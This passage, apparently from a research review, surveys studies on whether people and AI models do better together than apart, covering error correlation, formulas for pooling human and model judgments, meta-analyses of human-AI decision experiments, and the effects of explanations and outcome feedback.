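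The framework implies that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, but this holds only where most of what the person knows is also available to the AI. The argument is that an AI that improves by reading more of the same archive repeats about the same share of what the person knows, so overlap stays fixed while capability rises past the upper threshold. However, the archive may run out before the AI reaches that threshold. Suppose a doctor has ten signals, only two of which are in the medical records, and the records contain ten signals in all. Overlap is 20%, and the AI would need about 33 signals to pass the threshold, but it can't have more than ten unless someone gives it a new source of information, such as a camera in the consulting room.

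### When the error correlation is unknown

In the MIT model, a person who understood the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person may be unable to use advice safely, because they don't know how good it is.

Byun and Wilder give the example of a scientist who wants a language model's help in choosing experiments. The scientist can quickly get a thousand predictions from the model and compare them with their own, but checking which are right would take a thousand experiments. So the scientist knows how often the two sets of predictions agree, but not how accurate the model's are. Byun and Wilder ask when the scientist can use the model and be guaranteed to do no worse than by ignoring it, for any model quality within the range they consider possible.

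If the scientist knew how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, almost any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, their usefulness depends mostly on how the AI's errors relate to the scientist's. There is always a safe rule for using the predictions if they have some minimum relationship to the truth and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the scientist's. The scientist first works out what prediction to expect from the AI, given their own. If the AI's actual prediction is higher or lower than expected, the scientist adjusts their own slightly in the same direction.

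When the errors are positively correlated, a safe rule that gives the AI positive weight exists only if

γ < δ(1 − R²).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the scientist considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the scientist's own predictions explain. Byun and Wilder write the last factor as an equivalent ratio of variances. If the scientist's predictions explain half of the variation, γ must be less than half of δ, and if they explain 90%, it must be less than a tenth of δ. Better experts can therefore make less use of an AI that shares their errors. Byun and Wilder describe reliance on AI in this region as closer to automation than to complementarity.

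The same condition makes safe improvement possible in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay for an experiment that succeeds only if an effect is large enough. This case is harder because an encouraging prediction can lower the chance of success. Suppose the effect must reach 10, and the scientist expects 6 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives a 16% chance. A mildly encouraging AI prediction might raise the expected effect to 6.5 but reduce the standard deviation to 3, which lowers the chance to 12%. Byun and Wilder's rule therefore uses cautious upper and lower limits on the chance of success, and overrules the scientist only when those limits show that the other decision is better.

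Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, with 7,383 human forecasts. It was 0.216 on a set of 43 survey experiments in social science, for which people had predicted the size of the effects.

The first figure, which seems to leave almost no room for complementarity, probably overstates how much people and the AI think alike. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, much of the correlation comes from the events being hard to predict. On yes-or-no questions, two forecasters who stay near 50% will both be too low on every event that happens and too high on every event that doesn't, even if they have never looked at the same evidence. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%. Statistical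 recalibration reduced it to 0.154, and adding the AI left it at 0.154.

In the survey experiments, the AI's predictions were much less accurate than people's (a mean squared error of 0.0285 against 0.0104), but adding them to the recalibrated human predictions still reduced the error from 0.00524 to 0.00510. Byun and Wilder also tried several prompts to make the AI's errors less like people's. Only the prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning made the two sets of errors negatively correlated, and only in the survey experiments. It raised the AI's own error to 0.0351 but lowered the combined error to 0.00490, about 6% below the error of the recalibrated human predictions alone.

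All of these comparisons are with the human alone. Byun and Wilder call the improvement complementarity, but in this report's terms they test for human augmentation. Their guarantee doesn't show that the pair beats the AI, and their data are a poor basis for that comparison because they recalibrated only the human predictions.

### Do people count evidence twice?

The evidence that people neglect correlation in this way is mixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that this neglect helped to explain how radiologists used AI in an earlier experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. Of 12 models, the one that best fitted the radiologists' stated probabilities assumed that they ignored the dependence between their own reading and the AI's. But in that model they also gave the AI's advice too little weight.

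Kovach and colleagues' own experiment fits the theory less well. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. When participants had put the probability above about 62%, hearing "over 21" hardly changed their answer on average, although someone who takes agreement as independent confirmation should become more confident. Participants changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a confident belief. A model with correlation neglect predicted their answers less accurately than two rival rules, in which people move towards a belief that fits the recommendation.

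This counts against the idea that agreement with an AI always feeds overconfidence. But it isn't a clean test of correlation neglect, because dropping that assumption didn't make the model fit better than competing models. The AI also gave only a verdict, with no probability or reasons, and people may respond differently to a detailed argument that repeats their own.

The MIT team extended their model to yes-or-no decisions and tested it directly in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). This version lets people differ in how aware they are of overlap and how much weight they give the AI. Distrust can help when the AI is weaker than the person. At 90% overlap, a person who neglects correlation but gives the advice half its normal weight needs an AI with only 0.60 times their own capability to benefit, instead of 0.80. But that person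 also makes worse use of a strong AI, so at 50% overlap the AI should decide alone once it has 1.41 times the person's capability, instead of 1.62.

Kong and colleagues applied this model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and rated their confidence, then answered again with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

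The clearest result was that workers gave the AI only about 28% of the weight that would be rational under the model. Part of this gap may come from how Kong and colleagues measured the advice rather than from poor judgment by the workers. The measure was the AI's success rate over as many as 50 attempts at each question, but a worker saw only one conversation and couldn't know that rate.

The test shows much less about correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues rejected the extreme case in which workers ignore overlap completely, but their estimates of workers' awareness of overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about 0.3 by one method and 1 by another. Overlap was also low. Their preferred estimates were 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, with the most in mathematics (20%) and essentially none in moral reasoning. Given how little weight these workers gave the AI, the model predicts that advice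 would make their judgments worse only above 86% overlap. The overlap in the experiment was therefore far too low to test the theory's most surprising prediction, that informative advice does harm. An experiment could test it by giving the person and the AI known pieces of evidence and varying only how many they share.

People may instead misjudge the value of advice more generally. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. People would behave this way if they gave advice about the same weight in every case. They would also appear to neglect correlation, because in Kong and colleagues' model a person who ignores overlap gives the AI's advice the same weight whether or not it is new.

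### Showing what is new

An interface that separated new evidence from old would help in both of the small cases above. In the first, it would let the person count each of the three signals once, reducing the error variance from 0.375 to 0.333. In the second, a note that the AI had used only evidence the person already had would be enough to bring the variance back down from 0.556 to 0.5.

*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's announcement of the later paper, suggests a less direct approach. If a radiologist is likely to take an AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right, the interface could show how uncertain the AI is and prompt the radiologist to look for other information. This could work where overlap is high, but where it is low, as in ChatBench, a warning could make things worse by leading people who already give the AI too little weight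 to give it even less. A designer would therefore have to measure the overlap first. Neither of the MIT team's papers tests an interface.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much useful information human and AI judgments contain, in a task where both judged videos of faces. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided decisions captured about 15%. People who saw the AI's predictions reached only about 30%. The analysis also found that the AI made more use than people did of whether a face flickered, and that this clue could improve people's decisions more than the AI's. An interface could point out the flicker as well as give a verdict, so that people could check whether they had already taken it into account.

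ChatBench indirectly supports showing people such details. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement between worker and AI using only the worker's confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

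## Human judgments used as input to a machine

After the workers had finished, Kong and colleagues simulated their rule for settling disagreements. Other researchers have built formulas meant for new cases. In a statistical combination, people and an AI judge the same cases separately, and a formula merges their answers. People's judgments help the machine, as the two hundred forecasters' did in the central bank example. Since neither side sees the other's answer, nobody can follow bad advice or reject good advice, and the results show how much useful information people's judgments contain.

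Most of the methods below get round Peng and colleagues' theorem by learning from past cases how far to trust each side.

### One of each against two of a kind

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* whether a human and a machine make a better pair than two humans or two machines. This is a harder test than complementarity because it compares the human-machine pair with other pairs rather than with one human or one machine. The comparison matters to anyone who could hire a second person or run a second program instead.

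One study used 1,200 photographs of animals and everyday objects in 16 categories, with each photograph distorted to four different degrees. The 145 participants classified 200 pictures each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks gave a probability for every category.

The Bayesian model assumes that the human and the machine each have a score for every category. The right category tends to score higher, but both sets of scores contain noise, some of it shared because a badly distorted picture can mislead both. The machine's scores are known, but the human's have to be inferred from the chosen category and the confidence rating. The model uses pictures with known answers to estimate how well the human and the machine each separate right categories from wrong ones, how people turn scores into ratings, and how strongly the noise in the two sets of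 scores is correlated. For a new picture, it calculates which category is most likely to have produced both answers.

Let a_H and a_M be the distance between the right category's score and the others for the human and the machine, in units of noise, and let ρ be the correlation. The accuracy of the best combination then rises with

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρa_Ha_M)/(1 − ρ²).

The same formula applies to two humans or two machines, and the mixed pair outperforms both if its r is higher than both of theirs. In the picture task, the correlation was about 0.33 for a human and a machine, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two machines. With those values, the formula gives the following gains from adding a partner to a machine.

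| Partner | Increase in r over the machine alone |
|---|---|
| Human as good as the machine | 23% |
| Human 90% as good | 17% |
| Human 72% as good | 8% |
| Human half as good | 2% |
| Human a third as good | 0% |
| Second machine, equally good | 8% |

A human is therefore a better partner than a second machine only if the human separates the categories at least 72% as well as the machine does. When humans are stronger, a machine has to be at least 79% as good as they are to be a better partner than a second human. A lower correlation between human and machine noise lowers these thresholds, but even if the noise were uncorrelated, the weaker side would still have to be at least 41% as good as a stronger machine, or 48% as good as a stronger human.

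Steyvers and colleagues compared 320 sets of real pairs and found that human-machine pairs did best in a similarly narrow range, when the humans and machines performed at similar levels. Pairs that included AlexNet, a weak network, sometimes did worse than two humans.

The mixed pairs classified 93.3% of the least distorted pictures correctly and 74.8% of the most distorted. When the formula used only the two answers, without confidence or any correction for the categories that each member of the pair tends to confuse, accuracy was 89.5% and 63.6%. Adding just the human's confidence rating of low, medium or high, which takes one extra click, raised accuracy on the most distorted pictures from 63.6% to 68.6%.

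These results are out of date as a measure of what machines can do, because the networks could only label pictures. The condition on accuracy and correlation doesn't depend on the technology, and researchers have since tested the idea with language models and with questions that have no fixed list of answers.

### How a weaker human can help a stronger model

The Bayesian model is slow and hard to extend beyond two partners. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced it with logistic regression, a standard way of turning several pieces of evidence into one probability, in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Yáñez and colleagues reported in the 2024 preprint that the regression took seconds to compute, compared with 12 to 13 days for the Bayesian model.

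They tested the method on the distorted pictures and on BrainBench, a test of predicting the results of neuroscience studies. Each BrainBench question shows two versions of a published abstract, one real and one with altered findings, such as "increases" in place of "decreases". GPT-4 had made the alterations in the 100 questions used here. Each of the 171 participating neuroscientists answered three of these questions, choosing the version they thought was real and rating their confidence on a slider. Three of Meta's Llama 2 language models answered all 100. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and its confidence was the gap between the two perplexities.

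The method first turns each partner's answer into a number. The size of the number is the partner's confidence, and the sign is positive for the first version and negative for the second. It then multiplies each number by a weight learned from other questions, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability that the first version is real:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M)).

Here x_H and x_M are the signed confidences of the human and the model, β_H and β_M are their weights, and β₀ is a constant. Each additional partner adds a term. Suppose the weights are 0.02 for the expert and 3 for the model, and the constant is zero. An expert who chooses the first version with a confidence of 80 contributes +1.6. A model that chooses the second with a perplexity gap of 0.3 contributes −0.9. The total of 0.7 gives the first version a probability of 67%, so the combined judgment matches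 the expert's choice. If the expert's confidence were only 30, the total would be −0.3 and the probability 43%, so the combined judgment would match the model's choice.

Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on one question at a time, using weights learned from the other 99. The experts alone were right about 70% of the time, and the models did slightly better. Adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. A model paired with an expert also did better than a model paired with another model.

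The experts were right more often when they were more confident: 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. To see why this helps, suppose a model is right in 78 of 100 cases: 54 of the 60 in which it is confident, and 24 of the 40 in which it is unsure. An expert is right in only 70 of the cases, but is sure of 30 and right in 82% of those. If these 30 are spread evenly across the 100, 12 of them fall among the 40 in which the model is unsure. The expert gets about 10 of the 12 right and the model about 7, so a formula that follows the expert in those 12 cases and the model in the rest is right in about 81.

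The formula uses confidence to choose which 12 cases to give to the expert. The expert must also make different mistakes from the model. If the cases that confuse the model also confused the expert, and the expert got only 60% of the 12 right, following the expert would not improve accuracy. When Yáñez and colleagues removed confidence from the formula, teams with an expert no longer reliably outperformed teams of models.

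In the picture task, by contrast, using confidence made no difference to the mixed teams and made teams of two machines worse, because the networks gave high probabilities too often for their confidence to be informative. Adding a person still improved every machine-only team on the most distorted pictures. A weighted vote was enough to produce this gain, because people and networks made different mistakes.

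The BrainBench result applies to people who are only slightly weaker than the model. Yáñez and colleagues chose the questions written by GPT-4 because the models' lead over people was smaller on these than on questions written by experts. They chose Llama 2 over models that did better on BrainBench because they expected a much stronger model to leave less room for complementarity.

### Diagnoses without a fixed list of answers

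*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) extended statistical combination to open questions such as diagnosis, where doctors rarely choose between just two options. The study, led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, used 2,133 cases and 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written cases. Five models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) each listed five diagnoses for the same cases.

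Software first matched different names for the same illness to a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. These points were multiplied by a weight based on the accuracy of the doctor or model that made the list. Suppose a model with a weight of 0.6 lists pneumonia and then a lung clot, and a doctor with a weight of 0.5 lists a lung clot and then heart failure. The clot scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, pneumonia 0.6 and heart failure 0.25, so the clot comes first. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

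Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, and the five models combined outperformed 85% of doctors. Adding a single doctor's judgments still improved every model's accuracy. The improvement was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest.

The models failed to list the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, or roughly 10 to 20 of every 100 cases overall. This is the most that one doctor could add to a model's five diagnoses, and the gain is smaller whenever wrong answers push the doctor's right one off the merged list. Groups of five doctors listed the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model had missed.

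Open questions make merging answers easier in one respect, because agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, two partners who are both wrong must give the same answer. The vocabulary in this study has more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong answers can easily differ. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a doctor, because two models shared a wrong first choice more often.

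Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for real clinics. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which may exclude very common and very rare ones, and the researchers dropped all cases with images. Doctors who work with an AI directly have also done worse than the formula. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians averaged 82% to 85% with an AI that scored 90% alone, although that gap was not statistically significant.

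### Mixed crowds

The value of different mistakes is even clearer when each person is a poor judge. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) formed crowds of people and language models to judge whether news headlines were genuine. Half of the headlines were real, and the other half had two social groups swapped, so that a finding about men became one about women. The average person was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The 18 models averaged 61%, and the best of them, GPT-4o, reached 72%.

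Abels and Lenaerts measured error overlap with the Q-statistic, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when one judge is never right where the other is wrong. Q is the difference between two products divided by their sum. The first product is the number of cases both judges get right times the number both get wrong, and the second is the number only the first judge gets right times the number only the second gets right. For the 100 invented cases in the table of reliance patterns, Q is (60 × 10 − 10 × 20)/(60 × 10 + 10 × 20) = 0.5. Abels and Lenaerts found that Q averaged 0.86 in groups of models, 0.39 in groups of people and 0.55 in mixed groups.

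The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. Its models are the ones that scored highest on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The method in the last column learns separate weights for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender.

| Group of eight | Simple average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With learned weights, eight people who were each close to guessing did about as well as eight good models, because the weights could reflect who was reliable on which topic. The mixed group scored six points higher than either group and nine points higher than GPT-4o alone. A simple average lost much of this information. The mixed group still scored highest among the groups averaged this way, but its 67.8% was lower than GPT-4o's score alone.

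Mixing people and models also reduced racial bias. In a simple average of eight models' ratings, genuine good news about White people scored 0.24 higher for believability, on a scale from 0 to 1, than genuine good news about African Americans. In the best mixed group, the gap was 0.04. All of these results come from a single set of headlines, and people and models may not differ in the same way on other topics.

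### Showing a model what people think

A researcher can also give the human judgment to the model and have the model combine it with its own, instead of using a formula. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tried this with GPT-4 and Claude 2 on 31 yes-or-no questions. The questions, on topics from interest rates to conflict in the Middle East, came from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which 925 people took part. Each model made a forecast, was given the median human forecast and then revised its own. The prompt included a warning against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

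| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The human forecast made the models 17% to 28% more accurate. Both models revised their forecasts more when they started further from the crowd's, so the crowd's forecast did influence them. Yet simply averaging the human and model forecasts was significantly more accurate than either model's own revision, so models, like people, make imperfect use of advice.

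These scores show that people helped the models, but the crowd's own score on the same forecasts is needed to tell whether the mixture beat the human crowd. The crowd also had more information than the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 had no internet access, while the forecasters could follow the news and had already been shown the crowd's forecast when the human median was taken. A model that can search the web would probably gain less from human forecasts.

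### Past outcomes and a widening gap

Learned weights need a record of past answers and outcomes. Yáñez and colleagues could learn from 99 other questions for each one they predicted, and Zöller and colleagues had hundreds of solved cases. A government that wants to forecast a rare kind of crisis has few comparable outcomes to learn from, and a company that installs a new model has to learn a new weight for it. A simple average needs no record. It worked well for the Metaculus forecasts but did worse than the best model alone on the headlines. Forecasting platforms such as SAGE also have to choose a rule for pooling forecasts.

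As models improve, people have less to add. Byun and Wilder's 2026 tests with GPT-5 models come closest to a recent check of this, but they measure what the AI adds to people's judgments. Testing what people add would require starting from the AI's own recalibrated forecasts.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when judgments are pooled, the differences between people are still more useful than the differences between models. People and AI models judged debates about little-known technologies, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. A weighted vote among people was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. No method of pooling AI judges produced a significant gain. But one of those judges, GPT-5.2, was right 85% of the time on its own before reading a debate.

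The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief. It still shows how a large gap in accuracy can cancel the benefit of making different mistakes. In the Bayesian model, a judge who is right 65% of the time on two-way questions is only 37% as good as one who is right 85% of the time. If their errors were correlated as they were in the picture task, adding the weaker judge would barely improve on the stronger one.

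Combining judgments with a formula also does not change people's understanding. The neuroscientists never saw the models' choices, so an expert with a mistaken idea about a brain region would make the same error on the next question, and the formula would have to correct it again. The doctors did see the right diagnosis after each case, but it came from the platform's editors, not the AI. A doctor who received only the merged list would have a ranking to act on but no reasons to check or give the patient.

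## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

In most experiments on AI advice, a person rather than a formula makes the final decision. Researchers collect cases whose answers they know. Some participants judge the cases alone, and others judge them while seeing an AI's answer. The researchers also score the AI by itself, which gives them the three scores they need to test for complementarity.

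*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a typical experiment. Each of 225 people recruited through Mechanical Turk classified 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or pictures of birds. A third worked alone, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and how accurate the AI was on certain kinds of case. The table shows the accuracies for two of the tasks.

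| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, but only the people who classified birds achieved complementarity. On the reviews, overruling the AI left people with four fewer right answers per 100 cases than the AI had alone. On the birds, it left them with 17 more, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

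*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses spotting fake reviews and naming birds as examples, and suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. People who scored 55% on the reviews, barely better than chance, had little basis for judging who was right when they disagreed with the AI. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

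### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported all three scores. They found 74 such papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. In the table, a positive number means people with AI did better than the benchmark. The intervals are ranges of plausible values for the true average.

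| Human with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, human stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

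On average, people did better with AI advice than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The review also gives slightly different figures (0.39 and −0.53) for results split by whether the human or the AI was better alone, probably because Vaccaro and colleagues fitted more than one model to that split.

People choose from a fixed set of options in a decision task and produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in a creation task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks went better because they mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the estimate for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish complementarity.

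The largest difference in the review is between cases where the human was stronger and cases where the AI was. People can't just have settled somewhere between their own answer and the AI's, because they would then never have outperformed both. The difference doesn't show why the human's strength matters so much. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so when the human was stronger, the stronger party usually decided. If the gain comes from having the stronger party decide, a stronger AI that receives a person's judgment before deciding might succeed where a person advised by that AI fails. These experiments can't test that, because the AI almost never made the final decision.

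Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result is compatible with a large loss or a large gain.

About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or bank. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the human alone, which often happens when researchers or journals prefer to publish successes. The true benefit to people may therefore be smaller than the average of 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this publication bias in the comparison with the better party.

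### The same comparison with language models

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were classifiers and other predictive models, built for one task and unable to hold a conversation. The review's search ended seven months after ChatGPT's release. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an early draft included two experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, but the team removed them after criticism from reviewers. The review's results also showed some sign of change over time. Among studies from 2022 and 2023, it found no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people supervise AI, points out.

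Vaccaro and colleagues have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with almost entirely different studies. Pairs fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This overlaps with the 2024 interval, so it is not evidence that pairs have got worse, but it also does not support the hope that conversation would solve the problem. Without the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the shortfall was 0.20.

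People and AI did better on both comparisons in experiments where they divided the work. That fits the small positive average in the earlier review, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as an idea to test in new experiments, because the studies with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways. *AutoAnalysis* also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often appear long after the experiment. The AI models in them are therefore weaker than current ones, and a stronger AI is harder for a human-AI pair to beat.

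Some experiments with language models report complementarity. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

That analysis extends the work of Chang and colleagues, who created ChatBench, and it conflicts with Kong and colleagues' finding that workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. The results may differ because a language model's accuracy when it works alone varies with the wording of the prompt and from one attempt to the next, so whether a pair counts as complementary can depend on how the researcher measures that accuracy.

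### Why explanations persuade without informing

The 2024 review found that AI explanations made no significant difference to how well human-AI pairs performed, even though an explanation could help people tell when the AI is wrong. For example, a doctor could ignore a diagnosis after seeing that the AI had based it on a smudge.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a flaw in eight studies that seemed to show that explaining an AI's advice improves people's decisions. In all eight, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one, people detected deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87%. When an AI is that far ahead, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot its mistakes. The same caution applies to *AutoAnalysis*,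 where explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone.

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences that supported the AI's answer.

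On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw its main reasons scored 88%. Every group with AI achieved complementarity on all three tasks, but no type of explanation, even those written by a human expert, significantly improved scores over showing the AI's confidence.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out, as some invented figures show. Suppose the AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews, and a person accepts 80 of the right answers and rejects 9 of the 16 wrong ones, for a score of 89. With explanations, the person accepts two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The person now rejects only 7 of the wrong answers, and the score is still 89.

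An explanation helps people catch errors only if it looks different when the AI is wrong, and highlighted words often don't. For example, an AI might misread a review as positive because it opens with praise, even though it ends with a complaint. The AI then highlights the praise, so the reader sees real evidence for the wrong conclusion and may never reach the complaint. When Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' comments, 29 people said they used the highlights to read faster, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

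Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer, and the cases that confuse an AI may be hard for people too. The AI also made some errors with high confidence, and this method gave no warning of those.

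### Ten studies with feedback

Participants in Bansal's experiment learned after each case whether they had been right. Experiments in this field rarely give such feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026) that its absence has made human-AI pairs look worse than they could be. People who never learn the right answer can't find out how good they and the AI are, or which kinds of case each gets wrong.

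Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Only 10 had given participants outcome feedback, and none had compared people who received it with people who didn't. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. The table shows their estimates of how human-AI pairs performed compared with the better of the two alone. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

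| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The clearest result is the loss when people had explanations but no feedback. Both estimates for studies with feedback are positive, but their intervals include zero, so feedback may have produced no complementarity. Among the studies with explanations, those with feedback did better by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered in the studies without explanations.

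They interpret this as a sign that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the truth. Someone who sees a highlighted phrase, accepts the AI's answer and then finds out it was wrong learns something about what a bad explanation looks like. Without feedback, people can't tell a convincing explanation of a wrong answer from a good explanation. This fits Bansal and colleagues' findings on persuasion and would explain why explanations had no overall effect in the 2024 review, which combined studies with and without feedback.

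But the studies being compared differed in more than feedback, so the comparison can't establish cause. The estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes from four papers, including Bansal's, which deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Close matching makes complementarity easier with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues checked other characteristics of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. With only four papers, though, such checks can't separate feedback from everything else those experiments had in common.

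Bansal's experiment is also a cleaner test of part of the idea, because everyone in it received feedback and only some people, chosen at random, saw explanations. If feedback made explanations helpful, those people should have outperformed the people who saw only the AI's confidence, but they didn't. Both sets of results could still be right if feedback keeps explanations from doing harm but doesn't make them useful.

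The re-analysis may understate the value of learning, because most of the studies reported only average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found three datasets that recorded each decision in order. In these, participants came to side with a better AI over time, but only when the task gave them informative signals about when to do so.

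### What people learn when they find out the answer

According to idw's announcement of the re-analysis, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Berger's team also hopes that chatbots could help people learn by making it easier to give them personal feedback and explanations. A set of experiments published a month later varied feedback directly, which none of the 74 papers had done.

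Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. For each student, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers also randomly chose which students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

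The fifth conversation in that experiment was about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded students to give up the right answer.

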